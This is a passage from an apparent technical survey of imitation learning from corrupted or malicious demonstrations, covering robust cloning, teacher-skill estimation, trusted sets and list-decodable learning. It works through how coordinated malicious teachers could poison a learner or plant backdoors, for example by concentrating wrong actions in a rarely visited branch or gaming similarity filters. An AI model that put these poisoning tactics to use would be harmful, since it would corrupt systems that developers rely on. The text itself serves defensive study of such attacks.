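Any method that has only the corrupted samples will have some unavoidable error of order $\varepsilon$. If two policies disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of decisions, an adversary who controls that share can make one teacher's data look like the other's. For sorting inputs into two classes, *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives an algorithm whose error rate is at most the contaminated share plus an amount that more data can make arbitrarily small. With 10% bad data and enough samples, the error is at most about 0.1, compared with the 0.316 in the bound for Robust Behavior Cloning.

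The dependence on the horizon has a different source. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot exactly represent the behaviour in their data. The paper does not study attacks, but corrupted data can create the same situation, because the mixture of good and bad behaviour may match no policy in the class the learner can represent. The paper measures error over whole runs by squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Minimising the log-loss can make the learner's error larger than that of the best policy in the class by a factor that grows with the horizon $H$. In the worst case the factor is infinite, because the log-loss rules out any policy that gives zero probability to even one recorded action.

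A different estimator, the $\rho$-estimator, keeps the factor constant. Like Robust Behavior Cloning, it compares pairs of policies in a min-max problem, but Rohatgi and colleagues consider it computationally impractical. The tournament method of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues is also statistically optimal for learners that cannot represent the teacher, but it is not a practical algorithm. Changing the log-loss may not be enough, since any loss that sums over single steps has a factor of at least order $H$. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can make the factor nearly constant, even for simple linear models.

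In text generation, if 10% of whole documents are bad, the mixture lies at a squared Hellinger distance of at most about 0.1 from the good documents. The results above suggest that the $\rho$-estimator would then lose about 32 points out of 100, ignoring constants, regardless of the documents' length. But if 10% of single decisions are bad, scattered at random, practically every run of 100 steps contains at least one bad decision.

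Median-of-means also depends on how the bad samples are grouped. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026) applies it to logs of AI agents that contain tool failures and adversarial prompts. Its theorem assumes that fewer than half of the batches are corrupted. The error then falls toward zero as the inverse square root of the amount of data. Corruption multiplies the error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the share of bad batches. This factor is 1.7 when 20% of the batches are bad and 10 when 45% are.

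This is consistent with the floor in Liu and colleagues' bound. If the number of bad samples is fixed, batches can grow with the data and most will stay clean, because ten bad samples spoil at most ten batches, whatever the batch size. But if a fixed share of the samples is bad and the bad ones are scattered, every large batch will contain some.

### Results on simulated robots

Robust Behavior Cloning did far better in experiments than its guarantee suggests. Liu and colleagues tested it on four robots in the PyBullet physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant. The teacher was a program already trained on each task, and its actions were motor commands between −1 and 1. The researchers replaced the actions in randomly chosen samples with either the extreme values −1 or 1 or random values in between.

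The first series used 60,000 samples and raised the corrupted share from 0% to 20%. Ordinary cloning got much worse as the share rose, while the robust version stayed close to the teacher's return throughout. The second series fixed the share at 15%, used extreme values and varied the number of samples from 5,000 to 80,000. The robust version nearly matched ordinary cloning trained on the same amount of clean data. Ordinary cloning trained on corrupted data did not reach the teacher's level even with 80,000 samples.

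More data would not help the ordinary clone, because these experiments used squared error instead of log-loss, and with plenty of data a clone trained that way learns the average of the recorded commands. If the corrupted commands average zero and make up 20% of the data, every command the clone learns is about 20% too weak. A median can be completely unaffected by the corrupted commands.

The robust version took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the teacher's performance as ordinary cloning did on clean data. To speed it up, Liu and colleagues trained on several batches around the median instead of one. They also point out that ordinary cloning reached the teacher's level from very little clean data, so compounding errors may matter less in these tasks. That would help explain why the results are much better than the worst-case bound.

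In the tests, the researchers corrupted only the actions, although the theory allows an adversary to change the states too. They also chose the samples to corrupt at random, rather than corrupting the whole output of particular teachers. Good samples therefore remained a large majority in every part of the task, and no bad samples were designed to work together.

### Reweighting by the learner's own likelihood

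The main competitor in these experiments was an earlier method that keeps the log-loss but gives suspicious samples less weight. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, first train an ordinary clone. They then train a new policy on the same data, with each sample weighted by the probability that the old policy gave to its action:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \, \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

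Repeating this makes common actions more common. In the maze, where 70% of the recorded choices are correct, the first clone takes the correct exit 70% of the time. The second takes it 84% of the time, because the two options have weights of $0.7^2$ and $0.3^2$. After five rounds, the number Sasaki and Yamashina used, the clone takes it 98.6% of the time, and the average return rises from 7 to about 9.9.

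Their full method also splits the data into five parts, trains one policy on each and averages the five policies. Both ideas helped. The table shows average returns over four simulated robots with noisy demonstrations, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the good teacher:

| | One policy | Five policies averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| With reweighting | 0.37 | 0.75 |

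The average is 0.75, but results vary widely between robots, from 0.36 on Walker2d to 1.06 on HalfCheetah. The method also takes about 25 times as much computation as a single clone.

Reweighting can work even when most samples are bad, as long as the bad actions are scattered. In another experiment, Sasaki and Yamashina pooled equal amounts of data from 20 noise levels between 5% and 100%, so just over half of the actions were random on average. Their method still matched the good teacher on all three robots they tested, while the adversarial method GAIL scored 0.11 or less. The random actions were spread over the whole range, so the correct ones remained the most common.

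Consistent bad actions are harder to remove. The method did worse when the noisy teacher's bad action was always to apply no force. For continuous actions, the reweighting favours the action with the highest probability density, and a minority can have the highest peak if its actions are nearly identical. For example, if 70% of the actions are good and vary around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the bad 30% vary around a wrong value with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the bad peak is about four times as high as the good one. Malicious teachers could exploit this by agreeing on a precise wrong action.

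Liu and colleagues object that reweighting can reinforce early mistakes. If a bad sample has a large weight in one round, the next policy copies it more closely and gives it an even larger weight. When only 40% of the recorded choices are correct, the first clone is right 40% of the time, the second 31% and the fifth 12%. Conversely, if the first clone hasn't learned a rare but important action, that action loses weight and becomes harder to learn. They found that their own method had the advantage even when data were scarce, which fits this explanation. However, a median can also pass over rare, important samples, because batches that contain them tend to have unusually high losses.

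*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same weighting to fine-tuning language models, in a method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The method multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token, and recomputes these weights at every training step instead of once per round. Since the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, the multiplication cancels the division, and each step has the same effect as minimising $1 - p$. A bad token then adds at most 1 to the loss, whereas its log-loss is unbounded.

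Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 15.9% accuracy on five tests before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning with the new weights. They did not add bad data, so the results are evidence of better generalisation but do not show whether the method resists malicious teachers.

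The feedback remains because a token that the model considers almost impossible has almost no influence on training, whether it is an error or something new and correct. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that the weighted loss gives a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective than the ordinary loss does, but also finds fundamental limitations. According to *PriFT* (2026), the anchored version adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the pretrained one. The penalty limits how far the model can drift by reinforcing its own choices, but it also ties the model to any mistakes in the reference.

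### A symmetric loss for adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation needs a different change, because its loss trains a classifier instead of a policy. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, make this classifier robust in a method called RIL-Co. They use a symmetric loss, in which the costs of the two possible labels for an example always add up to the same constant:

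$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = c$$

Here $z$ is the classifier's score, which is high for behaviour that looks like the good teacher's. The function $1/(1+e^{z})$ is symmetric, with $c = 1$, but the log-loss is not.

When a loss is symmetric, its values for the two possible labels add up to a constant, so wrong labels cancel against right ones. In a simplified version of the argument, a share $\alpha$ of the demonstrations is good, and the classifier learns to separate all the demonstrations from a comparison set that is half the learner's own behaviour and half bad demonstrations. Bad behaviour then has the label "teacher" at weight $1-\alpha$ and the label "not teacher" at weight $1/2$. Only the difference between these weights matters, and it favours the correct label, "not teacher", by $\alpha - 1/2$. With 70% good demonstrations, this margin is 0.2. If good demonstrations are in the minority,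 the margin is negative and the classifier learns to prefer bad behaviour.

The demonstrations have no labels showing which are bad, so RIL-Co uses the classifier's own predictions as labels, a technique called pseudo-labelling. A classifier trained on its own predictions could reinforce its mistakes, just as reweighting can, so RIL-Co uses co-training. Two classifiers learn from separate parts of the data, and each provides labels for the other. This helps if their errors are independent. If several teachers share a bad habit, both parts of the data will contain it, and the classifiers may agree on the same wrong label.

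Tangkaratt and colleagues tested the method with up to 40% noisy data and found it more robust than earlier methods. It needs no true reward, but unlike Robust Behavior Cloning, it needs practice in the environment, which took 20 million steps in their experiments. Pan and colleagues add that such methods use a single proportion of good behaviour for all the demonstrations, so they may be less suited to teachers whose skill varies widely.

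### Adding a small trusted set

Some recent work uses a trusted set so that most of the main data need not be good. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a classifier to tell trusted runs from runs in the main data. If the classifier gives a run a probability $d$ of being trusted, the run's weight in cloning is $d/(1-d)$, limited to between 0.001 and 2. The policy trains on the weighted main data and uses the trusted runs only through these weights.

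The bound on the learner's error has no term for the corrupted share as long as the upper limit on the weights is at least 1 divided by the clean share. A limit of 2 therefore covers corruption of up to 50%. The bound does include the classifier's average error, multiplied by 9 at this limit. Adding more runs to the main data doesn't remove that term, so the guarantee depends on how well the classifier can learn to recognise good behaviour from a small trusted set.

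On four simulated robots, the method kept over 80% of its clean-data performance with up to 60% of the runs corrupted, while ordinary cloning lost about 8 percentage points for every 10 points of corruption. The corruption was mostly random noise, shuffled records or reversed rewards rather than coordinated bad behaviour.

Pandian and Baheri also report strong results when every run is corrupted, including a return above 10,000 on HalfCheetah, versus about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. This is hard to attribute to finding clean runs, because no clean runs were left and the policy does not train on the trusted runs. Their theory does not cover this case.

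Other methods try to correct noisy demonstrations instead of discarding them. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) repairs the recordings with a generative model before cloning them, and *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) changes the loss so that a robot can infer from imperfect attempts what a person meant to do. Both suit honest mistakes better than attacks, since a malicious teacher may have no good intention to recover.

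### When bad samples form a local majority

Bad samples can make up a small share of the whole dataset but a large majority in one part of the task. Malicious teachers can cause this by steering their runs into states that honest teachers rarely visit.

Suppose that ten teachers each make 100 runs of ten decisions. Partway through a run, a teacher can enter a side branch, make one decision there and return to the main route. The seven honest teachers enter the branch in 7 of their 700 runs and take the correct action there. The three malicious teachers enter it in all 300 of their runs and take the wrong action there, but act correctly everywhere else.

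Each malicious run contains two bad decisions, the turn into the branch and the action taken there. In total, 600 of the 10,000 decisions are bad, or 6%. But in the branch, 300 of the 307 recorded decisions are bad, or 98%.

An ordinary clone that samples its actions enters the branch in 31% of its runs and acts correctly there only 2.3% of the time. After five rounds of reweighting, the learner enters the branch in only 1.7% of its runs, because most recorded runs stay on the main route. But the bad action is the common one inside the branch, so the learner's chance of acting correctly there falls to practically zero. The harm is now rare, but an attacker who can push the learner into the branch will get the wrong action almost every time.

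Robust Behavior Cloning doesn't solve the problem either, although the data meet its conditions. At 6% corruption it can use batches of five, which gives 2,000 batches, and the bad decisions spoil at most 600 of them. But at least 85% of the batches contain no decision from the branch. Two policies that differ only in the branch therefore tie on the median batch, and the objective does not favour the correct one. Whenever the practical algorithm trains on samples from the branch, 98% of them are wrong.

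This failure is consistent with the theorem, whose bound allows an error of order 0.06. The branch accounts for 7 of the honest teachers' 7,000 decisions, so a policy that is always wrong there adds only 0.001 to the average squared distance from the good teacher. No loss computed from these samples alone could reliably identify the right action at the branch, because coordinated bad samples outnumber good ones there.

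A trusted set would help only if it covered the branch. If Pandian and Baheri's classifier is trained on enough trusted runs to recognise good behaviour in the branch, it can give the 300 malicious runs the minimum weight of 0.001 and the 7 honest ones a weight of about 1.4. The clone will then act correctly in the branch about 97% of the time. But a trusted set of 50 runs has a 60% chance of containing no visits to the branch. The classifier may then reduce the weight of good and bad runs there alike, which leaves the bad majority in place. Teacher labels would be easier to obtain, and they would show that just three teachers made 300 of the 307 visits, a pattern that methods for scoring teachers can use.

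## Scoring teachers and trajectories without a reward

Each teacher supplies many demonstrations, and each demonstration contains many decisions. A learner that knows which decisions came from the same teacher can judge them together, which helps it distinguish an occasional slip from repeated errors that suggest a lack of skill or an intent to mislead. Without a reward, the learner needs some other sign that a decision was wrong, such as disagreement with other teachers or with a trusted set of demonstrations. An attacker who knows which sign the learner uses can try to avoid showing it.

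### Estimating skill and policy together

Beliaev and colleagues built ILEED (Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators), which fits one good policy and every teacher's skill at the same time. Each teacher $i$ has a list of numbers $\omega_i$, one for each of several hidden abilities. A neural network $f$ gives each state a list of the same length, which describes how much that state depends on each ability. The teacher's skill in state $s$ is

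$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s) \cdot \omega_i\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If there are $K$ possible actions, the model assumes that the teacher acts with probabilities

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{K}.$$

A teacher with skill 1 follows the good policy $\pi$, and one with skill 0 picks actions at random. For continuous actions, the good policy is a mixture of bell curves, and lower skill makes all of them wider.

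The learner starts without knowing the good policy or the skills, so it adjusts $\pi$, $f$ and all the $\omega_i$ together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Teachers who agree with the current policy get higher skill estimates, which give them more influence on the policy. The process can settle on a poor solution, so in the grid-world tests Beliaev and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points and kept the result with the highest likelihood. If every skill is 1, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

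The same data can have two explanations. Suppose teachers choose among three actions in the proportions 80/10/10. They may be experts following a good policy that mixes the actions this way, or they may have skill 0.7 while the good policy always takes the first action. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the fit recovers the true policy if it already has the right $f$ and the abilities needed in different states overlap enough that changing a teacher's skill in one state changes it in others.

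They report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%, but in eight of those 21 the published averages are tied with the best competitor. In a grid world with moving obstacles, ILEED scored 0.91 and ordinary cloning 0.18 when only one teacher in ten was competent. But ILEED also led 0.94 to 0.63 when all ten teachers followed the good policy 99% of the time, so telling good teachers from bad can't explain the whole advantage.

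The results on human data raise a similar doubt. Six people of three skill grades steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. The table compares ILEED's success rate with that of a strong form of cloning that remembers earlier steps:

| Grades in the data | Cloning with memory | ILEED | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
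| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| All three | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0 |

The benefit was largest within a single grade, and it disappeared when the data included all six people. If it came from discounting weak teachers, it should have been largest where skill varied most. But the mixed sets also contained more demonstrations, which may have left less room for improvement.

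ILEED's skill estimates ranked five groups of chess players correctly by rating, using only their endgames and not the rules, although the estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933. The best evidence for the method comes from three grid-world tasks played in succession, where each of three teachers was an expert at one task and almost random at the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best teacher and 0.10 for ordinary cloning. Its score fell to 0.19 when it estimated only one skill level per teacher, and to 0.10 without labels showing which teacher gave each demonstration.

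### A teacher who is always wrong

ILEED succeeds in the two-exit maze, even though its model doesn't allow for teachers who are worse than random. The best fit assigns skill 0 to the three teachers who always choose wrongly, which gives each of their choices a probability of one half under any policy. Their data therefore don't affect the learned policy, so the learner always takes the correct exit and scores 10.

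The opposite explanation, that the three are experts and the other seven choose at random, fits worse only because it treats 70% of the data as random instead of 30%. The fit depends on the number of samples rather than the number of teachers, so this explanation would fit better if the same three teachers supplied 60% of the recordings.

A longer list of possible actions also helps bad teachers. Suppose that each junction has $K$ exits and the three bad teachers agree on one wrong exit. Rating them at skill 0 gives each of their choices a probability of only $1/K$, which adds $0.3 \ln K$ to the average log-loss. Rating all ten teachers as experts and copying the 70/30 split adds 0.61 for any $K$. Rating the bad teachers at skill 0 therefore gives the lower loss with up to seven exits. With eight or more, the best fit is ordinary cloning, which rates the bad teachers as experts. If they supply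 only 10% of the data, this happens with 26 or more exits.

Continuous actions resemble a very long list, and a policy made of several bell curves can fit one of them to a shared mistake. Pan and colleagues tested ILEED on shared mistakes, using six teachers that mixed the actions of a well-trained program with those of an undertrained version of it. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, ILEED averaged 1,428 points and ordinary cloning 1,342. The undertrained program scored 1,266 and the well-trained one 6,766, so neither method learned much from the good actions. Pan and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor state embeddings (the lists that $f$ produces) and to states that the data do not cover, but the calculation above suggests that mistakes shared by all the teachers would be a problem even with good embeddings and full coverage.

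An attacker can also earn a good rating and then misuse it. Suppose the three bad teachers in the two-exit maze choose wrongly at the sixth junction and correctly at the other nine. With a single skill per teacher, which Beliaev and colleagues used in three of their four experiments, the best fit rates the attackers as experts, because a lower rating would make their 27 correct choices less likely. The policy therefore copies the 70/30 split at the sixth junction. With a separate skill for each junction, the fit lowers the attackers' ratings only at the sixth, and the learner takes the correct exit.

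Separate skills don't help in the side branch, where three malicious teachers made 300 of the 307 visits. Treating the malicious teachers as random there leaves 300 decisions unexplained, while treating the honest teachers as random leaves only seven. The model fits better with the attackers as the branch's experts, so the learner always copies their wrong action. Counting each teacher once would reverse this if all seven honest teachers had visited the branch, but an attacker could respond by registering under more names.

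### Keeping the demonstrations that fit together

Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning, by Hussein and colleagues, scores whole demonstrations instead of teachers. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a policy's actions are. Hussein and colleagues reason that a bad demonstration contradicts the others, which makes the combined behaviour less predictable.

Like maximum entropy IRL, the method matches the demonstrations' average features, here features $f_j(s,a)$ of state-action pairs. Many policies can do this, so it takes the one with the highest entropy, which assumes nothing beyond the match. This policy has the form

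$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j f_j(s,a)\Big),$$

where the numbers $\lambda_j$ come from the fit. The robust version gives each demonstration $d$ a weight $w_d$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{w} \max_{\pi} \; -\sum_d w_d \sum_{s,a} p_d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad \sum_d w_d = M.$$

Here $p_d(s)$ is the share of demonstration $d$ spent in state $s$, and $\pi$ must match the features of the weighted demonstrations. The maximisation picks the policy for a given set of weights, and the minimisation looks for the weights that make this policy as predictable as possible. The developer chooses $M$, the number of demonstrations to trust, in advance.

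The derivation in the paper's appendix implies that, for any given policy, the best weights are 1 for the $M$ demonstrations with the lowest average log-loss and 0 for the rest. The method therefore looks for $M$ demonstrations that a single policy can explain well, and clones those. As with ILEED, the search may not find the best solution.

What an attacker can do depends on $M$. In the maze example, each of the ten teachers contributes one run. With $M = 7$, the seven good runs agree completely, and any other set of seven would mix good and bad runs. With $M = 3$, the three bad runs agree as completely as any three good ones, so the objective does not favour the good ones. $M$ must therefore be larger than the number of runs malicious teachers can coordinate, but no larger than the number of good runs. If the developer sets $M$ too low, attackers may even have an advantage, because they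 can submit identical runs while honest people solve the same task in different ways.

Hussein and colleagues first tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid. They mixed two correct demonstrations with either one adversarial demonstration or three random ones, and the method gave the bad demonstrations no weight. The resulting policies were 83% and 92% accurate, respectively, compared with 100% for a policy trained on two correct demonstrations alone. The bad data may have little to do with the lower accuracy, because both mixed tests used the same correct demonstration twice, while the clean test used two different ones.

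Further experiments used two standard control tasks, Mountain Car and Acrobot, with adversarial demonstrations made by replacing the expert's actions with the opposite ones. The method removed these demonstrations and kept its performance, while ordinary cloning and two forms of inverse reinforcement learning got worse. Once adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones, every method did about as badly as a random policy. In the grid world, the method could still detect random demonstrations when they outnumbered correct ones, because random runs rarely match one another.

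### Guessing who took each action

Pan and colleagues' own method, LEOS-IL, relies on teachers mixing the same good and bad policies in different proportions. Suppose teacher A takes 90% of actions from the good policy, teacher B takes 10%, and both supply equal amounts of data. Then 90% of the state-action pairs from the good policy come from A, and 90% of those from the bad policy come from B. A program that learns to guess which teacher supplied each pair therefore also learns to separate good actions from bad ones.

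Let $f(s,a)$ now stand for the probability that a pair is good, $q_i$ for teacher $i$'s share of good actions, and $n_i$ for the number of pairs from that teacher. The method fits $f$ so that

$$P(\text{teacher } i \mid s,a) \propto n_i\,\big[\,q_i\, f(s,a) + (1-q_i)(1-f(s,a))\,\big]$$

predicts the teacher labels well. It starts from random values of $q_i$. After each round of fitting, it sets $q_i$ to the share of teacher $i$'s pairs that score above 0.5, and then it fits $f$ again. If all the $q_i$ end up almost equal, it starts over, because it has found no difference in skill.

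Swapping good and bad, by replacing $f$ with $1-f$ and each $q_i$ with $1-q_i$, leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. In LEOS-IL, an expert therefore checks a few pairs, and all the scores are reversed if most of those pairs are scored wrongly. Pan and colleagues used five checks and found that one worked about as well. The learner then practises in the environment for 3 million steps, using the scores as the reward, and keeps correcting them as it improves.

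In the Ant test where ILEED averaged 1,428 points, LEOS-IL averaged 6,085, slightly more than the 5,660 that the adversarial method GAIL reached when trained on only the good pairs. The teachers' shares of good actions ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the estimates of those shares were almost exact.

In a harder test, the shares ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15. At first, between 21% and 57% of the pairs that LEOS-IL marked as good were bad, depending on the robot. Practice reduced this to between 0.1% and 12%, and the Ant average was still 5,932. It is unusual for a method to work when 90% of the data is bad, but the researchers had set the share of data to treat as good to its true value, 10%. When they doubled this setting to 20% on Ant, the average fell to 1,757.

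The data in these tests also came from exactly two policies, as the method assumes. Real teachers have personal habits, and a program that learns to tell people apart can mistake a harmless habit for a sign of skill. The formula gives a high score to any action that only the most skilled teachers take, whether or not it is right. Attackers could exploit this by being slightly better than the honest teachers at most of the task, so that a wrong action of their choosing also scores highly. The expert's checks would seldom expose that action, since if it made up 1% of the pairs, five random checks would have about a 5% chance of including it.

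### Cutting demonstrations into parts

*Divide and Repair* keeps the sound parts of demonstrations using a method by Prithviraj Dasgupta of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who published a preliminary version in 2021. The method cuts every demonstration into two or three parts of equal length and compares each part with the corresponding part of demonstrations from a trusted set.

The method compares each part of a trajectory with trusted data in two ways. The occupancy measure counts how often a policy trained on the trusted data would visit the part's state-action pairs. The Fréchet distance compares the paths themselves, and is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. It can identify a sound path that runs close to a trusted one even if the two share no exact states. A classifier combines the two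 numbers to accept or reject the part.

The learner then trains a separate policy for each part of the task, known as an option, on the trusted data and any accepted parts. When it reaches a state near the end of one option, it switches to the next. The method "repairs" the learner's final behaviour but leaves bad actions in the recordings uncorrected.

The method still relies partly on rewards. Dasgupta used returns to label the examples that train the classifier. The method also accepts a part that the classifier rejected if the demonstration's return is close to that of trusted runs, so that it doesn't discard good solutions that look unfamiliar.

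Dasgupta tested the method on LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. One attack replaced consecutive actions with the ones that led farthest from the recorded path, and another swapped actions at points chosen from the gradient of the reward. The attacks altered 30%, 60% or 90% of the demonstrations. At 30%, ordinary cloning still scored about 270, as it did on clean data. At 60% and 90%, its median return fell as low as −549. The new method's median return was between 261 and 277 in every two-part test.

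Most of this recovery seems to come from the trusted set. In 12 of the 18 two-part tests with 60% or 90% altered demonstrations, the method rejected both halves, and the median return was 268.76 every time. Getting the same return under 12 different attacks suggests that the learner fell back on trusted data. In the other six tests, the method kept one half and averaged 270, so the halves it kept added almost nothing in this game. They could matter more if the trusted set were too small to teach the task by itself.

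The classifier correctly classified 75% of whole demonstrations, 69% of halves and 71% of thirds. As Dasgupta acknowledges, an attacker could fool it with a few wrong actions at important moments, because these need not move the path far from the trusted ones. The paper proves that a worse policy must produce different trajectories, but the proof sets the threshold for "different" to zero. A very harmful policy may still produce trajectories that differ by less than any threshold the classifier uses in practice. Attackers could also exploit the exception for high returns. The demonstrations in the Car Racing backdoor had correct actions and normal returns, so a check on returns would have accepted them. Dasgupta expects clever attackers to adapt and suggests modelling the contest as a game.

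### Judging teachers by a safety score

Live teachers can contradict one another while the learner is still training. *MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in simulated car racing, where the learner has to overtake an opponent. The method extends a version of DAgger in which the learner drives until a teacher sees danger and takes over. Several imperfect teachers take turns supervising, and the method records only what they do while in control.

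To find bad corrections, it uses the positions of the car and of the nearest obstacle, which may be the opponent or the edge of the track. The safety margin at step $t$ is

$$h_t = (x_t - x^o_t)^2 + (y_t - y^o_t)^2 - d^2,$$

where $(x_t, y_t)$ is the car's position, $(x^o_t, y^o_t)$ the obstacle's, and $d$ the smallest safe distance. (The published formula has a minus sign between the two squares, which appears to be a misprint.) The safety score is

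$$\sigma_t = h_{t+1} - (1-\gamma)\,h_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1,$$

and it turns negative when the margin shrinks too fast. With $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, a car with a margin of 1 must still have at least 0.9 at the next step. As soon as the score is negative, the method stops the run and deletes the last 70 steps, because the mistake probably began before the danger showed.

The remaining corrections may still disagree. The method treats two situations as the same if their laser scans of the surroundings have a cosine similarity above 0.95. Within each group of similar situations, it rescales the safety score and the car's speed to between 0 and 1, then adds them. The action with the highest total replaces all the others in the group.

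A driving score based on distance and speed is much closer to a reward than the evidence the other methods use. Sun and colleagues point out that the scores only select the data and do not serve as feedback in training, but someone still has to define good driving and measure it. For tasks such as conversation or cooking, nobody has such a simple formula.

In the main experiment, the five teachers were copies of a race-winning program that reversed its steering with a probability of 0.5, differing only in their random seeds. The trained policy collided in 21.2% of runs and overtook in 78.1%, compared with averages of 34.8% and 64.9% for the teachers. Even the best teacher collided in 29.1%. Sun and colleagues found that the teachers tended to crash in different parts of the track, so each could supply good corrections where another failed. Performance peaked after about 300 training runs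 and then declined, probably because bad corrections kept passing the filter and accumulating.

None of these teachers was trying to deceive the learner. A malicious teacher would not need a majority, because a single high-scoring action overwrites every similar one. It could also exploit the method's use of cosine similarity to compare scans. Cosine similarity ignores a scan's scale, so a wide bend and a narrow bend of the same shape can count as the same situation. The malicious teacher could demonstrate a fast, wide turn in the wide bend and earn top scores for both safety and speed. The learner would then copy that turn in the narrow bend, where it could hit the wall.

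## What demonstrations alone cannot settle

The methods so far all assume something about the bad teachers, for example that they are in the minority or that their errors are scattered. Without such an assumption, a learner that has only demonstrations cannot tell which ones are correct once half of the teachers are bad.

### The one-half limit

Suppose that ten teachers supply equal amounts of data from the two-exit maze. Five follow plan A and go left at every junction, and five follow plan B and go right. In world A, the left exits earn the points and the teachers who follow plan B are malicious. In world B, the right exits earn the points and the teachers who follow plan A are malicious. No learner can do well in both worlds:

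1. The recordings are identical in the two worlds, including the labels that show which teacher made which run.
2. A learner that has only the recordings must therefore behave the same way in both worlds. If it makes random choices, their probabilities are the same too.
3. At each junction, whichever exit the learner takes earns a point in exactly one of the worlds. Its average returns in the two worlds add up to 10, so in at least one of them it averages 5 or less.

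Flipping a coin at every junction also averages 5, so in the worst case the recordings don't help. More recordings would have the same even split. A malicious majority of six teachers can create the same split if four follow the wrong plan and one of the other two follows each plan.

The earlier methods that succeeded with mostly bad data had extra help, such as scattered errors or an expert's checks.

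### Returning a list of candidates

The learner can still narrow the choice down. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. In the maze, the list would contain plan A and plan B.

The list of candidate plans must grow as the share of good data, $g$, shrinks. If only 20% of the teachers are good, the bad ones can invent four other plans, each with as much support as the good one, so the list needs at least five entries. Charikar and colleagues look for algorithms whose lists have at most $1/g$ entries, or at most a fixed power of $1/g$.

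Such lists are possible because bad data either resemble the good data and shift the answer only a little, or differ a lot and form a separate cluster that gets its own place on the list. Charikar and colleagues estimate the average of a set of measurements with spread $\sigma$ to within an error of order $\sigma$ when more than half of the data are good. When half or less are good, the best entry on the list has an error of order $\sigma/\sqrt{g}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

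Knowing which decisions came from the same run limits the number of candidates. Recordings of whole runs through the maze leave two. If the recordings were cut into single steps, the demonstrations would be evenly split at each of the ten junctions, and any of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of exits could be the right one.

### Choosing with a small trusted set

A learner can use a trusted set to pick the right policy from the list of candidates. Suppose two candidates differ on a share $d$ of the good teacher's decisions. The chance that $n$ independent trusted decisions include none of these is $(1-d)^n$. With $d = 5\%$, 59 trusted decisions will include at least one with 95% probability. If the good teacher always takes the same action in the same state, one decision on which the candidates differ is enough to rule out the wrong one.

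Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted samples needed to choose the right candidate from a list to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. If every wrong candidate differs from the right one on at least 5% of decisions, 194 trusted decisions are enough to choose correctly among 1,024 candidates with 95% probability.

Conversely, a learner that would succeed with $k$ trusted samples can produce a list of candidates from untrusted data. It repeatedly draws $k$ samples and runs on each draw. If a fraction $g$ of the data is good, about $(1/g)^k$ draws should include one with only good samples. With half of the data good and $k = 3$, the list has about eight candidates.

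Using a trusted set this way selects an entry from the list but doesn't make any entry more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, so the final answer was inaccurate too.

Rare differences also take many trusted decisions to find. If two policies differ on 1% of decisions, 299 trusted decisions are needed for a 95% chance of exposing the difference, and at 0.1% the number rises to 2,995. The side branch described earlier accounts for 0.1% of the honest teachers' decisions, so checking it would take about 300 trusted runs. A trusted set that never contains a backdoor's trigger can't expose the backdoor.

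### Planning for the worst consistent reward

Without a trusted set, the learner can look for a policy that does acceptably whichever candidate explanation is true. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, describe the possible rewards by weights $w$ on features of each state, as in maximum entropy IRL. They keep the set $W$ of all weights under which every teacher comes within a chosen margin of the best possible return. The learner then solves

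$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{w \in W} J(\pi, w),$$

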